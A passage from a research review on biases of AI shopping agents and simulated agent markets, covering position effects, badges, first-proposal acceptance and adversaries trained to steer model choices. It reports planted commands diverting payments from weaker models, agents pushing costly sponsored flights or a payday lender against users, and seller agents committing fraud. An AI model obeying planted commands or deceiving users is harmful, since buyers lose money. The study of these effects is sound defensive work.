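U_ij = β_pos·x_ij + β_tag·t_ij + β_price·ln(price_ij) + β_rating·rating_ij + β_rev·ln(reviews_ij) + θ_j + ε_ij.

Here x records the row and column, t records the badges, θ is the product's own appeal (its brand, for instance) and ε is random noise. The β terms are the weights that best explain the agent's choices. If V_ij is the utility without the noise, the agent chooses listing j with probability

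exp(V_ij) / Σ exp(V_ik),

where the sum runs over all eight listings k on the page.

The weight of the top row, relative to the bottom row, was 1.224 for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.045 for GPT-4.1 and 0.344 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If eight listings differ only in position, Claude Sonnet 4 is exp(1.224), or 3.4, times as likely to pick a top-row listing as the one directly below it, so the top row gets 3.4/4.4, or 77 percent, of its purchases. The same calculation gives 74 percent for GPT-4.1 and 59 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Including the column weights in the calculation gives the share of each position in the top row. If position had no effect, every listing would get 12.5 percent.

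| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Whole top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.1% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 17.1% | 59% |

The top left corner is by far the best position for selling to GPT-4.1 but the worst in the top row for selling to Claude Sonnet 4. A platform that ranks products for human shoppers, on the assumption that the first position sells best, would be wrong about two of the three models.

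### What a place in the top row is worth

The price weight allows a conversion of position into money. For Claude Sonnet 4 it was −1.623. A seller who moves from the bottom row to the top can multiply the price by λ without losing sales if

1.224 − 1.623·ln λ = 0,

which gives λ = exp(1.224/1.623) ≈ 2.13. A desk lamp that costs $20 in the bottom row would therefore sell about as well at $42.50 in the top row. The premium is 91 percent for GPT-4.1 and 17 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

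A premium of 113 percent depends on the equation holding well outside most of the data, because the random changes doubled a listing's price only about 1 percent of the time. The equation fails when products are identical. If one of eight identical listings is 10 percent cheaper, it predicts that Claude Sonnet 4 will pick that listing about 14 percent of the time, but in the dominance test Claude Sonnet 4 picked it every time. Presumably price determines the choice when nothing else differs, but matters much less when the agent is also weighing brands, ratings and descriptions.

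So a shop would have to put a different, more expensive lamp on top to make Claude Sonnet 4 pay double, because listing the same lamp twice would not work. The buyer's loss would depend on how much better that lamp was, which the experiment did not measure. The same caution applies to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), which builds the 77:23 split between the rows into a simulated market.

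Badges also had strong effects. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the rate to 24 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 20 percent for GPT-4.1 and 43 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a "Sponsored" badge lowered it to between 8 and 9 percent. The scarcity notice had little effect or a slightly negative one. Trusting an endorsement can be rational, because on a real site it may indicate quality. But the agents could not tell that these badges were random, and they would not be able to tell if a platform gave badges to the products that earned it the highest commission.

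GPT-4.1 was the most sensitive to ratings. An extra 0.1 stars offset a 67 percent higher price, compared with 35 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 28 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. At that rate, GPT-4.1 would be equally likely to choose a $20 mousepad with 4.5 stars or a $33 one with 4.6. This preference is not necessarily a bias, but few buyers are likely to share it. It also makes fake reviews more profitable.

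### Missed discounts and ratings

The newer models were much better than the older ones at spotting a small discount. When one of eight otherwise identical listings was 1 percent cheaper, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 0.5 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 1 percent and GPT-4.1 9.3 percent. On a $20 item, GPT-4.1's mistakes would cost about 2 cents per purchase on average.

Small differences in rating led to more errors. When one listing was rated 0.1 stars higher but was otherwise identical to the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 passed it over 28.7 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 15.1 percent and the older GPT-4o 71.7 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it.

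Allouah and colleagues read the models' explanations for their failures. Sometimes a model had read all the listings as identical. In other cases it had identified the cheaper one but rejected it, for example because it favoured the "standard" price or treated the lower price as a possible display error. Reading the listings more accurately would not fix the second kind of failure. An honest seller who slightly undercuts the market may lose the sale because of the discount.

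### Instructions to ignore position

Allouah and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, which is to tell the agent that position should not influence it. They then added a sentence saying that the user was price sensitive. The table shows the price premium that a place in the top row was worth under each instruction, calculated from their coefficients as before. The starting values differ from the earlier ones because the researchers reran the experiment in September 2025.

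| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 105% | 97% | 40% |
| Ignore position | 80% | 75% | 23% |
| Ignore position, user is price sensitive | 11% | 7% | −3% |

Instructing Claude Sonnet 4 to ignore position would reduce the top row's share among identical products only from 78 to 74 percent. Allouah and colleagues call this change statistically insignificant, although the drop in the coefficient is more than three times its standard error.

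Mentioning the user's budget worked far better. The agents still favoured certain positions on the page, but price weighed so heavily that position rarely decided the outcome. The "Overall Pick" badge lost almost all its influence on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. However, the agents also gave ratings much less weight, which would not suit someone who wants a durable washing machine. Still, stating any clear priority probably reduces the page's influence on the choice.

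The bias persisted in another version of the experiment, where the agents received the eight products as a plain list of data with no page or pictures, so it does not come from misreading screenshots. Claude Sonnet 4's odds of choosing a product were 7.5 times higher when it was listed first than when it was listed last, and GPT-4.1's were 2.9 times higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the third position. Badges had an even larger effect than they did on the page, with "Overall Pick" raising a product's chance of being chosen from 10 percent to between 56 and 73 percent.

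### Updates and newer models

While Allouah and colleagues were writing up their results, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview version had very slightly favored the bottom row, while the official release clearly favored the top one. For identical products, the top row's share rose from 48 to 64 percent. Although the listings hadn't changed, the update also changed which lamp and which toilet paper the agent bought most often, and the Fitbit Versa's share of fitness watches fell by 25 percentage points. A platform or seller that had tuned its pages to the old version would have had to tune them again.

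Allouah and colleagues revised the study in December 2025. They report the same broad pattern on a poster that covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Position effects varied between these models, which were less likely to choose sponsored products and more likely to choose endorsed ones. They also preferred products that were cheaper, better rated and more widely reviewed. Position effects therefore persisted into at least one newer generation of models, but the effect sizes given above are for the earlier generation.

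More reasoning may weaken these biases. Allouah and colleagues left reasoning models out of their 2025 experiments because they considered such models too slow for shopping. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) varied how much reasoning five models did across 7,000 shopping sessions and compared the results with field data on people. The agents inspected more listings than people do, and a low rank reduced a listing's chance of inspection by less. Listings in the middle were the least likely to be inspected, which fits the finding that models use the middle of a long text less than its beginning and end, a pattern other researchers traced to the transformer architecture. Position affected which listing the agents chose mainly when they reasoned little. The strength of the bias may therefore depend on how much reasoning the deployer allows, and deployers have a reason to allow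 little because reasoning takes time and computing power.

### Nudges on a product page

A seller who cannot control the ranking can still add a line to the product page. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), Cherep, Ma and colleagues tested ten such lines on 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. Their system, ABxLab, intercepts a web page before it reaches the agent and changes a price, a rating or a piece of text. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one of the products in its cart. The two products in each of the 50 pairs came from the same category, had similar ratings and differed in price by at most 50 percent. In a third of the trials the researchers changed nothing, and in the others they added a line under one product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that the review site Wirecutter had picked it.

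When thirty people made the same kind of choice, viewing order shifted their choices by 4 percentage points, ratings by 5, price by 9.4 and the added lines by 9.9. The agents' largest shifts exceeded 90 points, and Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are "strongly biased choosers".

The numbers do not fully support that conclusion. An agent that always took the cheaper of two equally rated products would show the largest possible price effect, but it might serve its user better than a person who picks almost at random. Several of the added lines also describe things that matter to a buyer. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" halves the price per item, and a buyer has good reason to avoid a product that the shop will not take back. Of the four factors, only the order in which the agent saw the pages should clearly make no difference. The strong response to the added lines is still worrying, because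 a dishonest seller can type "best seller" at no cost and an agent that stays on the page cannot check it.

A test of eight common promotional devices on four models, described in Harvard Business Review (2026), found that only product ratings consistently influenced the models as they influence people. Scarcity messages and crossed-out prices had mixed or negative effects, much like the scarcity notice in ACES. However, Shulman's thesis at Brown University tested OpenAI's Operator with scarcity banners, claims of popularity and pushy "Buy Now" buttons, and found that such designs significantly swayed it. A button may work differently from a message because clicking it can help an agent finish a purchase.

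### Rewriting a listing for an agent

Sellers can also use a language model to rewrite product titles for AI shopping agents. In ACES, Allouah and colleagues recorded 200 purchases by each buying model in each category and picked one product at random. They gave GPT-4.1 that product's features and the sales figures of all eight products, and had it propose a new title. The new titles raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points. Most of this gain came from six of the 24 combinations of category and buying model, in which a single rewrite raised the share by 9 to 24 points.

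The best-documented case is a desk mat by Aothia. Its old title began "Aothia Leather Desk Pad Protector, Mouse Pad, Office Desk Mat". The new one began "Aothia Large PU Leather Desk Pad, Non-Slip Waterproof Mouse Pad", moving features from later in the title to the front. With the new title, GPT-4.1 as the buyer chose the mat 21.8 percentage points more often. Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 5.3 points more often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.0 points more often, which could be chance. GPT-4.1 had written the new title, and it may be better at writing titles that sway its own choices than those of other models. But the largest gain of all, 23.6 points, was for a phone cover whose title GPT-4.1 had written and whose buyer was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

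The experiment gave only one seller this help and only one attempt. A real seller could try dozens of titles on the same commercial model and keep the best. But if all eight sellers did so, much of the advantage might cancel out.

### Hidden package sizes and a fake deal

Shops have long made prices hard to compare by varying package sizes. If a 12-ounce bag of coffee costs $9 and a 16-ounce bag costs $11, the smaller bag has the lower price but is the worse deal, at 75 cents an ounce compared with about 69 cents. An agent can work this out only if it looks up the weights.

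*AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment by Wadi and Ma of McGill University in which eight models had to request each piece of information about coffee separately. The goal was vague in some sessions, and in others it was to find the lowest price per weight. Wadi and Ma also varied whether each request cost a simulated $10.

| Goal | Free requests | $10 per request |
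|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

The percentages are the average shares of sessions in which the models chose the coffee with the lowest unit price. When the goal was vague and requests were costly, the models often skipped the package weight and even the cents in the price.

Much of the drop to 29 percent may be sensible, since an agent that spends $10 to find out which coffee saves $1 loses money. It is more useful to compare the two goals when requests are costly. A clear instruction kept most of the models looking for the best unit price, much as a mention of the budget protected the agents in ACES. Real shops don't charge to show a product's weight, but they can put it on another page or inside a picture, so that finding it takes the agent more time and computing power. We don't know how much extra work an agent will do before it stops looking,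 but a shop could find out by experiment.

*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) tested nine models on Christmas shopping, with 6,156 purchases in total. The models bought an obviously fake deal 37 percent of the time. Claude Opus never bought it, so if every model made the same number of purchases, the other eight bought it about 42 percent of the time on average. A more or less convincing fake would have given a different rate, so the exact figure means little outside this trial. The gap between the models is more informative, because it shows that a current model can resist a trick that fools others. Claude Opus might still fail occasionally over more purchases, or fall for a better fake.

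### Sponsored flights and conflicting instructions

One widely reported result is better described as a conflict of instructions than as a bias. Wu and colleagues (2026), at Princeton and the University of Washington, had 23 models help users book flights. The deployer's standing instructions encouraged the model to promote a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, though according to Money.ca's *AI shopping agents may be steering Canadians toward higher prices*, they did not enforce this. Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

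In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on ten open models and two of the original ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, a request of about 30 tokens, the rate fell to 1.0 percent. For the two OpenAI models, it fell from 53 percent to zero. If the cheaper flight cost $300 and the sponsored one $600, a traveller who followed every recommendation from the open models would overpay by an average of about $140 per booking without the request and $3 with it.

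In ACES, nobody told the agents to favor sponsored products, and the word "Sponsored" made them less likely to buy. In the flight test, the deployer asked for sponsored products and the models recommended them. The difference suggests that the flight-test models were following an instruction and had no bias of their own toward sponsored products. They also changed their recommendations when the user gave a competing instruction, whereas the ACES agents kept favoring the top row even when explicitly asked not to. A stable bias in the models' judgment would probably have been harder to remove.

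However, the instruction was only an encouragement, so how much weight it received depended on the model, and a general tendency to put the company before the user could itself count as a systematic fault. Some behavior also went beyond following the instruction. Money.ca reports that models suggested sponsored tickets to users who had asked for non-sponsored ones, and sometimes praised the sponsored product in terms the researchers called "unrealistic". In the replication, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o recommended a payday lender to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials.

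The user loses the same money whether the agent is showing a position effect or obeying its deployer, but different people can cause the loss. An airline can change its own listing, but only the deployer can write the standing instructions, so an airline would have to pay the deployer to influence them. The remedies also differ. Better training might fix a position effect, but a model that obeys its deployer perfectly could still sell the traveller the $600 ticket. Asking for a table helps people who read the answer before they book. When an agent books on its own, a table may help only if writing out the prices changes what the agent chooses.

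### Are buyers who share a model easier to target?

Millions of people may soon shop through copies of a few models. Human shoppers differ in taste and attention, so a seller's trick usually works on only some of them. If copies of one model all react alike, a trick that works on one copy should work on all of them, whichever customer they are shopping for. The copies can also concentrate demand on fewer products. In ACES, the agents never bought some staplers that real shoppers buy.

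Shared models also make tricks easier to develop. A shop can privately test 50 page designs on copies of a commercial model, which it cannot do with human customers. The experiment with rewritten titles did this on a small scale. The first real customer would then see a page that had already worked on hundreds of simulated customers.

Differences between models limit how much a seller can gain by exploiting these biases. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire 45 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25 percent of the time. If a third of the customers used each of these models, the new title for the desk mat would have raised its share by 9.7 percentage points, less than half of what it gained with GPT-4.1 alone. A model update can also make a trick useless overnight, and two people using the same model may get quite different products if they give it different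 instructions about price. Only some weaknesses seem to be common to nearly all the models tested, such as a preference for products in the top row and for those the platform endorses, and the platform controls both placement and endorsements.

This protection depends on the platform not knowing which model each customer uses. Suppose again that a third of the customers use each model, and the platform wants to sell one of eight identical products. According to the ACES coefficients, the best fixed place is the top left corner, which would give the product 20.7 percent of purchases. If the platform could recognize each agent and put the product in that model's favored place, the share would rise to 28.2 percent. Harvard Business Review already advises merchants to treat each model as a separate market segment and adapt their promotions to the agent visiting the site.

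## Simulated markets in which AI agents trade with each other

A mock shop shows an agent all the products at once, and its sellers never reply. In a two-sided simulation, AI agents represent the sellers too. The buyer's agent has to search for businesses, choose which ones to message, compare proposals that arrive at different times and pay for one of them. It can therefore make mistakes that are impossible on a page of eight listings, such as contacting unsuitable businesses or paying before the best offer has arrived.

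### Magentic Marketplace

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, set up such a market at Microsoft with 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and home-improvement contractors in another. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search, send messages and pay, while the businesses' agents could answer questions and propose an order at a price. A purchase gave the customer a utility of

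U = V·F − P,

where P is the price, F is 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise, and V is twice the average price of the requested items. If those items cost $20 on average, V is $40. Paying $18 at a suitable restaurant yields $22, while paying $18 at one without the outdoor seating yields −$18. Real customers would still get some value from that meal, so the formula exaggerates the cost of a near miss.

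Bansal and colleagues compared the total utility of all purchases with what four simple rules would achieve. Two rules considered every restaurant that served the requested dishes, and picked either a random one or the cheapest. The other two did the same among only those restaurants that also had the right features, where picking the cheapest gives the best possible result. When agents had to write their own search queries and page through the results, the leading commercial models beat the two rules that ignored features. When they received the three best matches directly, several came close to the best possible result. The models were evidently good at questioning businesses and comparing the answers, and most of their shortfall came from searching.

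### More search results, worse purchases

Longer lists of search results made the purchases worse. The table uses figures from Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* article to show total customer utility when a search returned up to 3 or up to 100 restaurants. The best possible total was about 2,200, or $22 per customer.

| Model | Up to 3 results | Up to 100 results | Messages per customer at 100 |
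|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5–10 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | over 110 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2,000 | 1,100 | about 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10–15 |

(For GPT-5 with 100 results, the article's text gives 1,400, but its chart and the 44 percent fall that Bansal and colleagues report both point to about 1,100.)

Given more search results, Claude Sonnet 4's customers lost about $12 each, often because the model contacted businesses that did not sell what they wanted. Extra options should not hurt a rational agent, which could have done as well as before by reading only the top three results. A platform that charges businesses for appearing in its results could earn more from long lists while its customers did worse.

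Gemini 2.5 Flash messaged nearly every business on the list and still lost a fifth of its customers' utility, so contacting more businesses did not solve the problem. Bansal and colleagues suggest that conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter the model's context and make it more likely to receive a poor proposal early. This is especially harmful if the agent accepts the first proposal it receives.

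### Accepting the first proposal

The agents usually did accept it. The table shows how often they chose the first, second or third proposal they received from a restaurant.

| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

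Bansal and colleagues summarize this first-proposal bias as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, but not all their results fit that range. With contractors, GPT-4.1 took the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a 4.5-fold advantage. Where no agent took the third proposal, the ratio has no finite value. All the published shares are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model. The 14-fold advantage for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then rest on a single purchase from the third business. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the bias itself. In the weakest result, the agent took the first of three proposals nine times out of 15, and an agent choosing at random would do so nine or more times only about 3 percent of the time.

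The cost of taking the first offer depends on the offers the agent never considers. Suppose the agent loses nothing by waiting and each seller's price for the same meal is equally likely to be anything from $16 to $24. On average, the first offer costs $20, the cheapest of three costs $18 and the cheapest of ten costs about $16.73. If all the offers are identical, the agent pays nothing extra by taking the first one.

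Sellers facing agents that tend to accept the first proposal would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their food or cutting their prices. They could buy faster computers, switch to a smaller model that replies sooner, or send a proposal before finding out what the customer needs. The fastest seller could also charge more, since the agents would not compare its price with others. Bansal and colleagues measured how often agents took the first proposal, but not how bad a proposal had to be before they refused it, so the worst-case loss is unknown.

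Deployers might prevent much of this by adding a simple rule to the customers' agents, which ran on a basic program that alternated between reasoning and acting. The rule could forbid an agent to pay until three proposals had arrived or a minute had passed. A platform could also hold proposals back and deliver them together. The agent might then favor a certain position in the list, as agents did on the mock shop's product pages. Bansal and colleagues tested for this bias in search results by changing the order of three identical businesses. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, and only the small Qwen3-4B had a strong preference, for the last business.

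Training can also teach an agent to wait. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller's agent facing three buyers who opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, the agent pursued the buyer who had bid $10.50, never approached another who could have paid $40.11, and captured 1.5 percent of the available gain. After training, it quoted all three buyers the list price of $34.99 and held out until one offered $32.50, capturing 84.7 percent of the gain. This is a single pair of negotiations, but it suggests that the error is not limited to agents that buy.

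A search found no rerun of the first-proposal test with models from late 2026, but two studies from that autumn still treat order as a serious problem. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, measures a model's preferences only if the model first passes a check for order effects. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that shopping agents making a single choice strongly favoured options early in a list, though this is different from favouring offers that arrive first.

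### Fake awards and scare stories

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses lie in their descriptions. Some falsely claimed a Michelin listing or a food-safety certificate, some claimed 50,000 satisfied customers, and others warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. Qwen3-4B and OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B paid businesses more often when the businesses invented awards or popularity. Planted commands worked better than persuasion against the weaker models, and in some cases diverted every payment to the attacker.

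None of the businesses had a genuine award, so the test cannot show whether an agent recognizes false claims or ignores all claims about quality. An agent that ignores all such claims would also pass over a restaurant that deserved its award. Microsoft lists Claude Sonnet 4 as fully resistant too, but in the mock shop it favored products with a randomly assigned "Overall Pick" badge. It may give more weight to a platform's endorsement than to a seller's description of itself.

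### Ratings, guarantees and dishonest sellers

The businesses in Magentic Marketplace made one-off sales, so lying had no later consequences. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. After each purchase, the buyer could give the seller a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and later buyers could see each seller's totals. Sellers chose to make good or poor products and decided how to advertise them. The platform fixed prices at $8 for anything advertised as high quality and $3 for the rest.

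| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly advertised | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, honestly advertised | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, advertised as high | $6 | −$4 |

In half of the markets, a seller could also attach a guarantee backed by an $8 deposit. A buyer who received a poor product could pay $1 to challenge the seller and collect the deposit. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, cheating earns the seller 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from selling honestly once p exceeds one quarter.

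With ratings alone, about 46 of 357 sales (13 percent) were fraudulent. With guarantees, 14 of 462 (3 percent) were, and both sides earned more. Lei and colleagues conclude that the models exploit weaknesses in reputation systems on their own initiative, but the sellers' instructions made profit their only objective and allowed them to advertise any quality they liked. Part of the evidence also comes from interview questions with only two possible answers. Every seller said it would switch to low quality in a final round, but the question included the suggestion to do so "to maximize profit".

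The buyers had far more money than they needed to buy every product on offer, and they bought them all, so a bad rating did not reduce a seller's sales. A seller that cared only about profit would have cheated every time, which makes the low rate of fraud more surprising than the fraud itself. The buyers' behavior was also a weakness, since they kept paying $8 to sellers who had a financial incentive to cheat them.

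No cheating seller seems to have lost a deposit. Both sides gain equally from an honest sale, but the seller gains $10 more than the buyer from each fraud. In the markets with guarantees, sellers earned an average total of $1,625.40 and buyers $1,485.40. The $140 difference is exactly what 14 unpunished frauds would produce, and each forfeited deposit would have reduced it by $15. Unless the reported totals exclude penalties, the cheating sellers either offered no guarantee or sold to buyers who did not challenge them. Guarantees appear to have changed what sellers chose to offer, but buyers would have to refuse unguaranteed claims of high quality to stop the remaining fraud.

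Ratings are even weaker if a seller can discard a bad rating. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) created a used-car market in which one dishonest seller controlled several of the 12 accounts. The seller advertised poor cars as better ones and replaced any account whose share of positive reviews fell below 30 percent with a new one rated 80 percent. A poor car was worth $5,000, so a buyer who paid $30,000 for one lost $25,000.

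The buyers avoided most of the fraud. When the dishonest seller held three accounts, it took less than 5 percent of revenue, and when it held nine, it took 10 to 17 percent, depending on whether the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. But the remaining mistakes were expensive, and with six dishonest accounts, Gemini buyers lost heavily on average. Telling buyers to check each price against the claimed quality and the seller's ratings reduced the fraudulent share of revenue by about 30 percent and brought them close to breaking even. The seller followed a fixed rule for replacing accounts, and a seller that abandoned accounts sooner might have deceived more buyers.

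*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used newer models in a market for second-hand goods, where 100 agents both bought and sold for 30 simulated days. The agents' instructions required honest descriptions and allowed them to list only what they owned. Even so, in a market run entirely on GPT-5.5, sellers promised a single item to more than one buyer 143 times. The platform made this easy because it did not reserve an item after a seller accepted an offer.

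Wang and colleagues then told 20 of the agents to exploit other traders and tested five models in that role. The share of their completed sales in which the item was missing or its condition was overstated rose from 15.4 to 33.4 percent. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 13.9 to 55.5 percent, but for GPT-5.5 only from 13.1 to 16.2. Average weekly earnings per agent increased from $20 to $33, mostly from sales of goods the sellers never had.

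Much of this gain depended on how the platform handled inspections. It showed buyers only the condition stated in the listing, so even a careful buyer could not detect a lie. Wang and colleagues recalculated the earnings on the assumption that inspections revealed the truth and buyers then refused the item. The cheats' advantage nearly disappeared, as they earned $18.18 a week, compared with $17.65 under ordinary instructions.

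### Price wars

Selling agents can also harm their own principals without being dishonest. In the other market that Karten and colleagues built, five firms sold the same product for 365 days. Each unit cost them $1, and every shopper was a simple program that bought from the cheapest firm it could see. When shoppers could see three firms, 87 percent of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67 percent of the firms run by GPT-5.4 and none run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. These percentages are rough because each setting was run only three times. The firms also paid a 5 percent tax on their cash at every step, which made it hard to save for bad days.

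Firms typically failed after undercutting each other until they sold below cost. Selling below cost can be rational, because a firm that outlasts its rivals can raise its prices, and the survivors in the Gemini markets charged 3.4 times their costs. Shoppers therefore gained during the price war but lost afterwards. But at most one firm can win a price war, so it is a poor strategy for five copies of the same model.

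Telling some firms to hold their prices above cost often helped stabilize the market, but not when shoppers could compare all five firms. In that case, more than 65 percent of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when all five had the instruction. The shoppers used the extra information well, but the sellers responded badly to the competition. In Magentic Marketplace, by contrast, longer lists confused the buyers. Where the instruction did stabilize the market, shoppers ended up paying 1.45 to 2.69 times cost.

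### When sellers adjust to the agents

The sellers in Magentic Marketplace did not learn from past sales, so they never discovered that speed was more profitable than quality. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) measured effects that a design with fixed sellers can miss. They simulated a car-rental market with 200 customers, half of whom received an AI assistant. The rental contract included a pre-selected extra that the company charged for unless someone cancelled it in time. Customers without help cancelled it in time in 36 percent of rentals, compared with 97 percent for customers whose assistant could cancel for them.

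When the rental companies kept their terms fixed, an assistant saved its user an average of $13.70 a day. Once the companies could respond, they cut their fees but raised their daily rates by $4.40, and the saving fell to $8.70. About $3.70 of that came from getting a car at all, since customers without assistants sometimes ended the day without one and had to take taxis. Huang and Xiao found no clear effect on customers who never had an assistant, whose spending rose by $0.40 a day (confidence interval −$0.60 to $1.30).

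A test with fixed sellers would therefore have overstated the assistants' benefit by more than half. For a bias that sellers can exploit, such a test would probably understate the loss, which should grow as sellers learn to use the bias. The rental companies had only 24 periods to adapt and were still changing their prices at the end, so sellers that learn over thousands of rounds could reach quite different terms.

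## Adversaries trained to steer a model's choices

A seller can train a computer program to learn which tactics steer a model's choices before using them in the market. In most of the experiments so far, researchers suspected a particular bias, such as anchoring or a preference for the top row, and built a test for it. Someone who trains an adversary can do so without naming a bias, by choosing a goal, a set of permitted moves and a decision-maker to practise on. The program then learns by trial and error which moves work. It may rediscover a known bias or find a weakness that psychologists have never described.

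### Imitate, then attack

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) developed the method for use on people in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. Trial and error can take hundreds of thousands of training steps, far too many to run on volunteers, so the adversary practised on an imitation of them:

1. Record people's choices in an ordinary version of the task, with no adversary.
2. Train a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and the results.
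3. Train the adversary against this network by reinforcement learning, giving it a point whenever the network does what the adversary wants.
4. Turn the adversary on new people. The network follows each person's choices, so the adversary can estimate what they will do next.

The main task comes from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). A person chooses between two options 100 times and learns after each choice whether it paid. Before each choice, the adversary sets which options pay in that round. Its goal is to get the person to pick one option, the target, as often as possible, but it must make each option pay exactly 25 times. Even if it sets all the payoffs in advance, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules.

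The adversary learned to place the target option's rewards in rounds when people were likely to choose it, and the other option's rewards in rounds when they were unlikely to choose that one. It started with a run of rewards on the target, then used up the other option's rewards once a person was choosing the target steadily. If the person strayed, it rewarded the target more often for a while. The 157 people who faced it chose the target 70 percent of the time. In another task, people had to press a key at most signals but not at a rare one. Changing only the timing of the rare signals raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 rounds.

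An adversary is much less effective against a decision-maker it was not trained on. In simulations, the adversary trained on human data got the model imitating people to make the target choice 76 percent of the time, but a simple learning algorithm only 55 percent of the time. An adversary trained on that algorithm succeeded 73 percent of the time against it and 58 percent of the time against the model imitating people.

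Automated search also did no better than an algorithm written by hand. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a hand-written algorithm based on the theory that people like regularity. It rewarded the target option in a predictable pattern and broke the pattern when someone chose a different option. People chose the target 69.8 percent of the time.

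### Two planets

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, applied the method to four language models. Each model played a space explorer choosing between Planet X and Planet Y on each of 100 trips in search of gold coins. Before each trip, it saw the results of the earlier ones and answered with a single letter. The researchers first recorded 100 to 200 runs per model in which each planet gave a reward 25 percent of the time. They then trained a separate imitation and adversary for each model, with Planet X as the target and the same rule of exactly 25 rewards per planet. The table shows the share of trips to Planet X.

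| Model | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

Without an adversary, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 usually settled on one planet and stayed there, but the planet was X in some runs and Y in others, so their figures are averages of very lopsided runs. Their adversaries mainly had to make sure that the early coins were on X.

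All the models except GPT-3.5 settled on a planet soon after finding coins there. After a trip without coins, people switched planets about 40 percentage points more often than these three models did. The adversary could therefore place Planet Y's coins in rounds when the model was almost certain to visit X. GPT-3.5 was harder to keep on X because it sometimes tried Y, especially once X's coins had run out.

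Somewhat newer models have the same habit. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) gave the task to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model, without an adversary. At the least random setting, the models chose the same planet at least 80 times out of 100 in 90 to 97 percent of runs. After a trip without coins, GPT-4.1 switched planets 9 percent of the time and the other two 3 percent. If every such trip had the same 3 percent chance of causing a switch, a model would make about 33 of them on average before trying the other planet. A purchasing agent with this habit might keep reordering from the first supplier that delivered on time, long after the quality had dropped.

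### What the steering cost

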